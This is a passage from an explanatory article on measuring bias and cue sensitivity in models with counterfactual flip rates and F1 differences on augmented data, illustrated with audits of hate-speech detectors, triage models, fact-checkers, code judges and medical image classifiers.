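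Finally, the model answers both versions in separate requests, with the same prompt and settings. Testers should decide beforehand how to handle replies that are not answers. Chalehchaleh and colleagues dropped a statement if any version of it, in any run, drew a reply other than "true" or "false", which removed 7.2% of the statements for Phi-4. Dropping such items is safe only if they are equally common for every group, because otherwise a model that refused to judge women's statements would look perfectly consistent.

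### The formula and its variants

For N pairs, the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

Here xᵢ is an original item, xᵢ′ is its edited copy, and f(x) is the model's answer to x. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, so the flip rate is the number of changed answers divided by the number of pairs.

The flip rate counts all changed predictions the same way, whether they correct an error or introduce one, and whichever label they change to. In the earlier example, a greeting made a detector drop 30 of its 100 "hateful" flags and add no new ones. This corrected 18 errors and introduced 12. Variants of the flip rate count these kinds of change separately.

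| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How often does the cue change an answer? | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Harmful flip rate | What share of the right answers does it spoil? | 12 / 160 | 7.5% |
| Helpful flip rate | What share of the wrong answers does it correct? | 18 / 40 | 45% |
| Directional rate, "hateful" to "harmless" | How often does it remove a flag? | 30 / 200 | 15% |
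| Directional rate, "harmless" to "hateful" | How often does it add a flag? | 0 / 200 | 0% |
| Conditional rate, first answer "hateful" | What share of the flags does it remove? | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Conditional rate, first answer "harmless" | What share of the cleared comments does it flag? | 0 / 100 | 0% |

The harmful flip rate is the share of initially right verdicts that become wrong, and the helpful flip rate is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right, so both need labels. Brown and colleagues calculated both when they tested how experts' notes sway AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly as many harmful flips as helpful ones. But it had been right about three times as often as wrong, so the notes turned 11% of its right verdicts wrong and corrected 33% of its wrong ones. Many of these corrections don't reflect better judgement, because the note happened to be true. Brown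 and colleagues also tried ways of making the judges resist the notes, which reduced helpful flips more than harmful ones. When such a fix lowers the overall flip rate, much of the drop may therefore be lost corrections.

Finding the direction of a flip requires no labels. Conditional rates, which are calculated separately for each original answer, are most useful when a model rarely gives one of its answers. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 comments and a cue removes ten of the flags, the flip rate is 1%, but half of the flags are gone. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) calls the two conditional rates the positive switch rate, which is the share of negative answers that turn positive, and the negative switch rate, which is the share of positive answers that turn negative.

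Some tasks have more than one acceptable answer. For example, two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether to admit a patient. A model that switches between two acceptable answers because of the patient's race is biased, even though neither answer is wrong. For these tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues define a version of the flip rate that counts only pairs in which both answers lie within a clinician-approved range. They have built it into their software but have not yet reported results with it.

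When a cue has more than two versions, such as seven religions or ethnic groups, testers can calculate the flip rate in two ways. They can compare the versions two at a time, or they can count an item whenever any version gets a different answer from the rest. Morla and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison, because the any-difference rate rises with the number of versions even if the cue has no effect. For example, if a model answers "harmless" to 5% of hateful comments at random, two versions of a comment get different answers 9.5% of the time, but with seven versions, at least one gets a different answer from the rest 30% of the time.

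With three versions and two possible answers, the any-difference rate is always 1.5 times the average pairwise rate. If the answers differ at all, one version gets a different answer from the other two, so two of the three pairs differ.

### Other measures called "CFR"

Papers often shorten "counterfactual flip rate" to CFR, but Chalehchaleh and colleagues use CFR for the conditional flip rate. Morla and colleagues credit the name "counterfactual flip rate" to earlier work on agents that check the quality of contact-centre calls.

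The correct flip rate, another name for the both-correct rate, is also abbreviated CFR, which causes a more dangerous confusion. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to memes whose image and caption are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a machine printing banknotes with the caption "look like a million bucks". Editing the caption or the image makes each meme harmless, so the correct label changes. The best model reached only 35% on 457 pairs with edited captions and 25% on 1,050 pairs with edited images. A reader who mistook the 35% for an ordinary flip rate would conclude that the model reacted too much to the edits, when it reacted too little.

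| "CFR" stands for | Type of edit | What it counts | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual flip rate | Label-preserving | All changed answers | Low |
| Conditional flip rate | Label-preserving | Changes among items with a given first answer | Low |
| Correct flip rate | Label-changing | Pairs with both answers right | High |

Saha and colleagues report both the plain and the correct flip rate. The difference between them is the share of pairs that a model gets exactly backwards. Extra training of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, raised its flip rate on the image pairs from 18.5% to 30.9% but its correct flip rate only from 16.3% to 20.6%, so the share it got backwards rose from about 2% to 10%. *iFlip* (2026) uses the plain formula for another purpose. It explains a model's answer by generating edited texts meant to change that answer, so a high "label flipping rate" means success.

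### Seven versions of the same hateful sentence

Wang and Song used the flip rate to examine models whose scores would satisfy most developers. Their September 2026 audit used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Four language models judged every version and gave a short reason for each judgment.

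The models had similar balanced accuracies on the whole suite, but their verdicts on hateful templates changed with the group at very different rates. The percentages below are any-difference rates, meaning the share of templates for which a model's answers to the seven versions were not all the same. When the answers to a template disagree, between 6 and 12 of the 21 possible pairs differ, so Hy4's 10.5% corresponds to an average pairwise rate of 3% to 6%.

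| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Of these, the statement about women missed | Excess misses for women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 34 (10.5%) | 30 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 20 (6.2%) | 16 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 7 (2.2%) | 6 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 3 (0.9%) | 2 | 0.6 |

MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy and the fewest mixed verdicts, while DeepSeek has the highest accuracy but changes its verdicts about seven times as often as MiniMax. For three of the four models, at least 80% of the mixed templates include a missed statement about women. Random variation can't easily explain this pattern, because it would spread the misses over all seven groups.

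The last column measures this concentration. For each hateful template, Wang and Song give the model 1 if it missed the version about women and 0 if it caught it, then subtract the share of the six other versions it missed. A model that misses the women's version and one other scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The excess miss rate is the average over all hateful templates. Since the wording and the right answer are the same for every group within a template, the excess can come only from the group's name. The intervals for Hy4 (5.4 to 11.2 points) and DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6) are well above zero. Hy4 also missed immigrants more often than other groups, by 2.9 points.

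These gaps barely change an overall score. Hy4's excess of 8.3 points amounts to about 27 of the 2,275 hateful statements that the 325 templates produce. Closing the gap would raise recall on those statements by 1.2 points and balanced accuracy by 0.6, less than the margin of error of about 0.7 on Hy4's balanced accuracy.

The reasons the models gave suggest why they missed hateful statements about women. Hy4 judged "I really can't stand women like you" to be "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" and therefore not hateful. When the same sentence named trans people, it called the remark an attack on a group and flagged it. Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for both kinds of wording. Hy4, GLM and DeepSeek treated the hostility as personal, or denied that it targeted a group, in 56% to 73% of the hateful statements about women that they missed. They did so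 in at most 7% of the statements they caught that used the same templates with other groups. In 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM, the model read the missed statement about women as personal and referred to protected status for another group.

A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict, and a search for fixed phrases can misread a sentence. The contradiction remains either way, because a remark about "women like you" and a remark about "trans people like you" are either both personal or both aimed at a group. The flips alone do not show which reading is right. That depends on HateCheck's labels, which mark both remarks as hateful.

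Wang and Song then tried to reduce the gap by adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women went from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but a real improvement can't be ruled out, since the interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5. Both remaining excesses are still clearly above zero, so the definition did not close the gap. Even with the definition, DeepSeek treated a threat to murder "that woman" as aimed at an individual, but flagged the identical threat against all six other groups.

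The definition also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration, and Hy4 now missed 13 statements that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition did not list immigrants. A strict reading of the definition could justify that change. Under that reading, swapping "Muslims" for "immigrants" can change the correct label, so the prompt has changed what the flip rate measures.

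### Direction: which patients lose when the answer changes

Young and Matthews's audit of emergency triage shows why a flip rate should be reported with the direction of the flips. Triage nurses in the United States rate patients on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale where 1 means immediate resuscitation and 5 means not urgent. Young and Matthews built short case descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital, keeping each patient's real age, symptoms, vital signs and medication but inventing a first name. They made 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differ only in the patient's gender and name, choosing the new name from the same racial group, and had five models rate both descriptions in each pair. A flip is any difference between the two ratings, in either direction.

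They also counted how often the woman's version got the less urgent rating and divided by how often the man's version did. A ratio of 1 means the flips went against women and men equally often, and a ratio above 1 means they went against women more often. The flip rate and the ratio together give the share of all pairs that flipped in each direction, which the middle columns show.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratio (95% interval) |
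|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |

Nemotron changed its rating nearly four times as often as DeepSeek, but its flips disadvantaged men only slightly more often than women. DeepSeek's flips disadvantaged women more than twice as often as men. Before the study, Young and Matthews had decided to call a model systematically biased if its flip rate was above 15%. By that rule only Nemotron is systematically biased, while DeepSeek, whose flips were the most one-sided, is classed as concerning. Nemotron is still a poor triage tool, because a patient's rating depends on something close to chance,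 but this problem needs a different remedy from DeepSeek's.

Another condition in the audit separates the two faults more clearly. Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, which made the two texts in each pair identical. DeepSeek still rated 11.9% of these pairs differently, almost exactly its earlier rate, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Someone looking only at the flip rate would have concluded that removing the patient's identity made no difference.

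The group comparisons that hospitals might run instead would not have revealed the gender bias either. The share of patients DeepSeek rated as high urgency differed by 2.4 percentage points between men and women, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable. Men and women given the same urgency level were admitted to hospital at nearly the same rates.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of flips with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flipped. If gender had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. On chest pain, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating in 91 flips, and the man got it in 10. With no gender effect, one would expect about 50 of the 101 flips to go each way, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a split of 91 to 10 is about eight standard deviations from even.

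Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that a test of direction can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different cases. GPT-4.1-Nano may be an example. Its overall ratio of 1.11 is consistent with no lean, but its ratio was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.16 for those aged 45 to 64 and 1.68 for those over 65. Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 in the youngest group to 2.13 in the oldest. Ratios for single age groups are based on fewer flips, so they are less certain than the overall figures.

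The main edit changed both the name and the gender, so Young and Matthews repeated the test on two models, changing each alone. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, and changing only the name, to another of the same gender, gave 1.02. The stated gender therefore accounts for much of its lean. Gemini leaned against women only when both the name and the gender changed. Gemini's separate tests are harder to interpret because they ran through a different provider from the main test and all produced flip rates of 18% to 19%, above the original 11.7%.

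A flip does not show which of the two ratings is right. Young and Matthews caution that their counts measure disagreement, not harm to patients. The written cases also leave out much that a nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks and breathes.

### A speaker's gender and the truth of a claim

Chalehchaleh and colleagues found both instability and a lean in a task where gender should matter even less. They gave six models political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, each with a neutral ("Assembly Member"), male ("Assemblyman") and female ("Assemblywoman") version of the speaker's occupation. The models had to answer "true" or "false".

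The share of statements for which at least one version got a different verdict ranged from 9.79% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.13% for Llama-3.2 3B. Between the male and female versions alone, 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts changed. Part of each figure is noise because the models gave somewhat random answers by default. Chalehchaleh and colleagues did not measure how often the verdict changed when the same question was repeated.

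Five of the six models had a small but statistically significant gender lean. Gemma-3 12B, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.2 3B were more likely to label a statement false when the speaker was a man, and Phi-4 and Qwen-3 when the speaker was a woman. Llama-3.2 3B labeled about 13% of statements false from a man but true from a woman, and about 11% the reverse. These flips nearly cancel, so its overall rates barely differ by gender. Across all six models, the share of false statements caught and the share of true statements wrongly rejected each differed by at most 2.81 percentage points between male and female speakers. Comparing F1 scores by gender would therefore have shown little, even though almost a quarter of Llama-3.2 3B's verdicts changed with the speaker's gender.

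The choice of reference version also affects the flip rate. GPT-4.1 Mini changed about 6.5% of its verdicts between the male and female versions, but more than 10% between the neutral version and either of the others. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that its safety training makes it more consistent when a prompt mentions gender. A simpler possibility is that "Judge" became "Male Judge", and the model may react to the odd phrase as much as to the gender. Comparing male with female versions largely avoids this problem, since both are equally unnatural.

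The assumption that the right answer stays the same is also weaker for some edits. In one statement, a former president vouches for his own accuracy on the campaign trail, and an edited version attributes the statement to a "Former Female President". No woman has held the office, so a model that treats that version differently may be reacting to a speaker who does not exist.

In five of the six models, verdicts flipped more often on true statements than on false ones, by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points. The conditional flip rate shows the risk to an honest speaker more clearly. Of the statements that Llama-3.2 3B called true with a neutral job title, it called 33.9% false when the title was male.

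## What does the F1 difference on augmented data add?

A flip rate does not show whether a cue makes a model do its job worse. The F1 difference measures that loss. Testers make augmented data, which are copies of the test items to which they have added a chosen cue or in which they have changed it. They then score the model on both sets:

F1 difference = F1 on the original items − F1 on their augmented copies

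A positive F1 difference means that F1 is lower on the augmented data. If a detector has an F1 of 0.80 on plain comments and 0.70 on the same comments with an author's name attached, the F1 difference is 0.10. The calculation needs labels, and the edits must not change the correct label of any comment.

*Beyond True or False* (2026) uses an F1 score to measure the reasoning in language models' software vulnerability reports, before and after rewriting the code without changing what it does. The score fell by 26.7% on average with a basic prompt and by 14.5% with a prompt guided by a catalogue of known weakness types. With the guided prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's score instead rose after the rewriting, from 51.5% to 57.8%, an F1 difference of −0.06. The rewriting added no information about the flaws, so a gain also suggests that the model reacts to the surface of the code.

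### What the two measures count

The effect of a changed prediction on F1 depends on the kind of change. Let D be the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN. For small changes, losing one true positive lowers F1 by about (2 − F1) / D, and adding one false positive lowers it by about F1 / D. If a detector has an F1 of 0.80 and a D of 200, its F1 falls by about 0.006 for each hateful comment it newly misses and by about 0.004 for each new false alarm. Changes in the other direction raise F1 by about the same amounts.

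The F1 difference is the net result of these losses and gains. In the greeting example, both were 0.072, so the difference was zero.

D leaves out true negatives, whereas the flip rate divides by all items, so the two can differ sharply when positives are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and a detector catches 16 of them and raises 4 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.80. If a cue then makes it miss 8 of those 16 and changes no other answers, the flip rate is only 0.8%, but F1 falls to 0.50.

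The F1 difference can also reveal a small, consistent shift that random variation hides in the flip rate. Suppose a model's answers vary from run to run, and it flags each hateful comment with probability 0.5 without the cue and 0.4 with it. On average, its answers to the two versions differ for 50% of the comments. But two runs on the original would also differ for 50%, and two runs on the edited copy for 48%. The cue therefore raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average noise, although it lowers recall by ten points. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this excess grows with the square of the shift in probability, so a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence that the cue has no effect.

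### Four combinations of flip rate and F1 difference

Matched data from *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) show how differently the two measures can behave. The study tested models that locate a button or field on a web page from a screenshot and an instruction. It scored them by accuracy, not F1, and counted a flip whenever a right answer became wrong or a wrong answer became right.

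When instructions described the target by its position ("the button above X"), zooming the page out to 70% flipped 21.5% of the outcomes for the model GTA-1 and lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points. Changing the page's style and button order also flipped 21.5%, but accuracy rose by 0.3 points. When the instructions named the target directly, shrinking the text flipped 4.2% of the outcomes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

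| Flip rate | F1 difference | Likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Near zero | The cue has little effect on this model with these items, or the model gives nearly every item the same answer | Smaller text: 4.2% flipped, 0.4 points of accuracy lost |
| Low | Large | The few changes fall mostly on rare positives or on the flags the model raises | Rare hateful comments: 0.8% flipped, F1 down by 0.30 |
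| High | Near zero | Many answers change, but gains and losses cancel; the cause may be the cue or random variation | New page style: 21.5% flipped, 0.3 points of accuracy gained |
| High | Large | Many answers change, mostly in one direction relative to the labels | Page zoomed out: 21.5% flipped, 7.9 points of accuracy lost |

A large negative difference belongs in the same rows as a large positive one. It means the cue moved the answers towards the labels in this test set, and the cue may move them away from the labels in another.

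### Which items carry the cue

Testers must decide whether to add the cue to every item or only to one class. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice matters. They asked six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to judge whether programs solved a given task. For each of five programming languages, they used 200 problems from a beginners' contest, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution.

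Moon and colleagues removed all comments from the programs, then tried six superficial changes. Three were comments that claimed expertise, admitted inexperience, or stated "correct code". The others were comments that misdescribed the task, random variable names, and unused functions. None of these changes affects what a program does. Moon and colleagues report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect programs, not F1.

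GPT-4o's largest drop in accuracy was 26.7 points, from 86.5% to 59.8%, on correct Java programs with comments that misdescribed the task. The same comments raised its accuracy on incorrect Java programs from 63.3% to 78.5%, because they made it more likely to reject any program. Llama 3.1 70B lost 29.7 points on correct Java programs and gained 8.0 on incorrect ones.

The test has equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, so these accuracies are enough to calculate F1. In the next table, "incorrect" is the positive class, as it would be for a bug detector. The table compares four ways of using GPT-4o's Java results.

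| Programs that carry the misleading comments | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs | F1 | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% | 0.72 | |
| All | 59.8% | 78.5% | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Only the correct ones | 59.8% | 63.3% | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Only the incorrect ones | 86.5% | 78.5% | 0.82 | −0.10 |

When every program contains the comments, the F1 difference is zero, although at least 21% of the verdicts changed. When only the correct programs contain them, the cue always points to the wrong answer, so the test measures the worst case. When only the incorrect programs contain them, the cue always points to the right answer and GPT-4o appears to improve. A team that expects the cue on all kinds of input should add it to every item, while a team worried about someone planting it to deceive the detector should add it only where it misleads.

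The choice of positive class also affects the F1 difference. If "correct" is the positive class and all programs carry the comments, F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.66. Moon and colleagues avoid both problems by averaging the absolute changes in accuracy of the two classes, so that a gain in one class cannot offset a loss in the other. Misleading comments changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 points across all judges and languages.

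### Scoring the copies alone or with the originals

Testers can also add the augmented copies to the original items and report one F1 for everything. With subscript o for the originals and a for the augmented copies, the pooled score is

pooled F1 = 2(TPₒ + TPₐ) / (Dₒ + Dₐ) = (Dₒ × F1ₒ + Dₐ × F1ₐ) / (Dₒ + Dₐ)

The second form follows because 2TP = D × F1 for each set. Pooled F1 is therefore an average of the two scores weighted by D, the number of positives plus the number of predicted positives. If there is one label-preserving copy of each item, both sets have the same number of positives. If the model also flags about as many copies as originals, the weights are nearly equal, and the pooled score falls by only about half as much as F1 on the copies.

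The table shows this for three possible results on the copies, using the hate speech detector with an F1 of 0.80 on 100 hateful and 100 harmless comments.

| Effect of the cue | TP, FP and FN on the copies | F1 on the copies | F1 difference | Pooled F1 | Loss visible after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of flags, more errors | 60, 40, 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Far fewer flags | 40, 10, 60 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
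| Far more flags | 90, 90, 10 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

Pooling hides 50% of the loss in the first row, 57% in the second and 42% in the third. It hides the largest share when the cue makes the detector flag fewer items, because this shrinks D and gives the detector's poor score less weight. Adding more copies of each item moves the pooled score closer to the score on the copies, so pooled scores from tests with different numbers of copies are not comparable.

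A batch's weight can also differ greatly from its share of the items. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with two batches of 10 and 90 items, on which a classifier has F1 scores of 66.7% and 80.0%. The plain average is 73.3%, but the pooled F1 is 79.6%. The small batch has one positive and two predicted positives, while the large one has 45 of each, so the small batch has 10% of the items but only 3% of the weight. If a cue affects a small batch of comments with few hateful ones, the pooled F1 will barely change.

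### Chest X-rays with a planted cue

Planting a cue of known strength in the training data shows whether these measures change with it. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, did this for classifiers that look for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The cue was whether the rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The researchers chose the training images so that effusion was linked to the back-to-front view, with the link starting weak and growing stronger over ten levels. An image generator then produced a copy of each test image as it would look from the other view.

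They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and not by F1. These are the results for three of the ten levels.

| Training images with effusion, front-to-back and back-to-front | AUC on originals | AUC on copies | Difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 17.9% | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.093 | 7% |
| 3.8% and 39.7% | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.153 | 25% |
| 0.6% and 81.0% | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.172 | 59% |

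Between the first and second rows, the score on the originals fell by 0.025, which a developer might attribute to chance, while the score on the copies fell by 0.085. In the last row, the classifier does little better than random guessing on the copies. Ordinary image changes, such as mirroring or small shifts in colour, did not produce more changed answers as the planted cue grew stronger, so the rise in changed answers comes from the view.

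The difference in the first row is 0.093, even though the view is only weakly related to effusion there. Part of that difference probably comes from damage done by the image generator. In a separate check, a classifier trained to judge the generator's output recovered the original effusion status from only 73% of images whose view the generator had changed, though some of the errors were the classifier's own. The increase from 0.093 to 0.172 is therefore better evidence of reliance on the view than either figure alone.

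Between the second and third rows, the share of changed answers more than doubled, but the difference in AUC grew by only 0.019. The score on the originals was also falling, and the difference between two falling scores can stay small even when both are poor, so readers need both scores as well as the difference.

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the classifiers. At the strongest level, duplicating training images with underrepresented combinations of view and disease gave the best AUC on the originals, 0.734, but only 0.581 on the copies. Adding training images with the view changed gave 0.712 on the originals and 0.683 on the copies, and cut the share of changed answers from 59% to 12%. A developer who looked only at the originals would therefore have chosen duplication, the weaker repair. The researchers used different versions of the generator for training and testing, so the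 classifier could not do well on the copies just by learning one version's quirks.

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, biased an effusion classifier by adding 0.5, 1 or 2 to its log-odds of disease for female patients. They measured cross-entropy, a loss that rises when a classifier gives the right answer a low probability. On the original images, the loss was 0.444 without the bias and 0.445, 0.443 and 0.502 as the bias increased, so it hardly changed until the bias was large. They also generated 16 versions of each image, covering two sexes and eight ages, and averaged the loss over them. This average rose with each increase in bias, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919.

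### A cue that reverses and a cue that disappears

Some researchers select test items by their cue instead of editing them. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, studied detectors of social bots, automated accounts that imitate people. They tied one property of the posts to the label in training, for example by using cheerful bots and angry humans. They then tested the detectors on users with the opposite pairing (angry bots and cheerful humans) and on a balanced mix in which mood was unrelated to the label. They did the same with emotion, topic and the values that posts expressed.

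Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy and report its relative drop compared with the same type of detector trained on a balanced mix. The average drop across the baseline detectors was 32%, but this combines two quite different tests. For a detector built on the language model RoBERTa, the drop was 50% when the cue reversed in the test and 17% when the cue carried no information.

The worst result came from mood on the TwiBot-20 dataset. When the cue was reversed in the test, accuracy was 68.2% after balanced training and 5.1% after biased training, a relative drop of 92%. On the balanced test, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 52.3%. With two possible answers, an accuracy of 5.1% means that the detector almost always followed the cue. The reversed test shows how much the detector relied on mood, but it does not predict accuracy in use well, because bots are unlikely to all change their mood at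 once.

The drops were much smaller where the posts contained better evidence. On the Cresci-2015 dataset, a detector trained on a balanced mix of topics was 98.5% accurate, and biased training lowered this to 94.1% on the reversed test. This is probably because a model relies on a cue most when the genuine signs of the label are hard to find.

The two test sets contain different users, so this design has no counterfactual pairs and yields no flip rate. Only the difference in scores is available. But comparing scores between the test sets would mix the effect of the cue with other differences between the users, so it is useful to compare two ways of training a classifier by their scores on the same test set.

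A small drop can also mean that the researchers failed to plant the cue. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested misinformation detectors on news texts that a language model had rewritten in contrasting styles. They paired each style with true or false items in training and reversed the pairing in the test. Averaged over 16 datasets, the accuracy of a detector built on the language model DeBERTa fell from 80.2% to 6.4% when the cue was simple or complex wording, but only to 74.6% when the cue was the author's apparent age.

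However, three human experts agreed closely when identifying explicit cues such as wording (0.902, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely agreed on the author's age and gender (0.035). The rewriting had hardly put age and gender cues into the text, so the small drop gives little information about whether the detector would react to an author's age. Wan and colleagues also prompted Llama 3 without training it on the biased texts. It lost only about two points to the wording cue, but it was right just 58.8% of the time before the cue was added.

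### What the difference shows after retraining

The F1 difference helps compare two versions of a detector whose ordinary scores are almost equal. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) trained DeBERTa to recognise fallacious arguments in news comments. The model tended to flag sound arguments as fallacious when they contained words such as "therefore" or "doctor". Singh used GPT-4 to write 703 pairs of nearly identically worded arguments, one valid and one fallacious, and added three copies of each pair to the training data.

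The second test had 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit discussions. Half were valid, and about 60% of the valid ones contained phrases that resemble signs of a fallacy, such as "experts say".

| Training | F1 on news comments | F1 on Reddit set | F1 difference (points) | Valid Reddit arguments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 86.2% | 67.7% | 18.5 | 64.0% |
| With the added pairs | 86.6% | 85.9% | 0.7 | 26.7% |

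Retraining with the added pairs raised F1 by 0.4 points on the news comments. On the Reddit set, the original model's F1 was barely above the 66.7% it would have scored by calling every argument fallacious. Retraining cut the number of valid arguments it wrongly flagged from 96 to 40 out of 150.

The Reddit items are not copies of the news comments, so the 18.5 points also reflect differences in topic and tone and the deliberate choice of difficult valid arguments. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in code. Detectors trained without written reasoning scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions but wrongly flagged many repaired versions of vulnerable ones, so the choice of negatives alone can change F1 a lot. Singh trained each model only once, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, though the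 fall in false alarms is probably too large to be.

The retrained model behaved differently on the two sets, although its F1 scores differed by only 0.7 points. Its precision was 86.0% and its recall 87.3% on the news comments, compared with 78.1% and 95.3% on Reddit. The news figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the valid news comments, roughly half its rate on Reddit. In F1, its higher recall on Reddit made up for its lower precision there.

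The difference can also shrink because the score on the originals has fallen. Moon and colleagues tried to make Gemini 2.0 Flash more robust by asking it to write test cases before judging a Python program. Misleading comments lowered its accuracy on correct programs by 10.9 points under the old prompt and by only 3.3 under the new one. But its accuracy on correct programs without the comments dropped from 79.7% to 63.8%. Even with the comments, its accuracy over correct and incorrect programs together was lower under the new prompt, at about 67% compared with 73%.

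## When does a flip rate mislead?

A flip rate can be low for a model that treats people unfairly and high for a cue that has no effect. It misleads when the model rarely changes any answer, changes its answers after any rewording, or gives different answers from run to run, and when the edits alter the correct answer.

### A model that never changes its answer

A low flip rate does not by itself show why a model rarely changes its answers. The model may be accurate, which limits how often it can flip, or it may give nearly every input the same answer.

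In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) found low flip rates in both an accurate model and a less accurate one. They asked language models to predict whether a particular person would believe a news claim, then swapped one fact about the person, such as living in a city or in the countryside. Mistral 7B had the lowest flip rate and Qwen2.5-14B also had a low one, but on the larger of the two datasets, Qwen predicted beliefs correctly 96% of the time and Mistral 70%. They warn that low flip rates do not guarantee fairness.

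A model can also give nearly the same answer every time on just one question. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients. The model said "yes" for 99 of them when asked whether the patient needed resources such as lab tests or a specialist. Its flip rate on that question stayed flat as the researchers reworded more of the text, while its flip rate on the other two questions rose from 5% or 6% to 13% or 14%.

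Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model that always chose the same action would top a ranking by their version of the flip rate, which counts only pairs with two clinically acceptable answers. A model could also improve its rank by giving unacceptable answers to borderline patients, because those pairs would drop out of the count. The researchers therefore plan to rank only models that meet minimum requirements for capability, variety of actions and the number of borderline cases left in the count.

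Edits that change the correct answer expose a model that never changes its answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms in patient descriptions and asked "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 87% of the patients and Llama 3.1 70B for 96%. Raising the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, flipped no more answers to the same question than a paraphrase did.

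### Any rewording changes some answers

Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording. Language models react to small changes of wording, so either change can cause a flip. Yang and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that should not change the prediction.

One study used 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those in which gender matters clinically. Each question had two altered copies. In one, the patient's gender was swapped. In the other, GPT-5.2 reworded one sentence, changing about the same share of the tokens as the gender swap did. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered all the versions.

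| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no more effect than paraphrasing. The comparison gives no good evidence that gender affects the smaller model's diagnoses more than any other rewording does, though someone who saw only the 14.9% flip rate might conclude that the model changes one diagnosis in seven because of the patient's gender. Gender does seem to affect the larger model's diagnoses, but it accounts for far less than the raw 7.4%.

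The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. Raising the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60% more than doubled the flip rate on two of the three patient questions. A paraphrase that changes too little text makes the cue's effect look larger than it is, and one that changes too much hides it.

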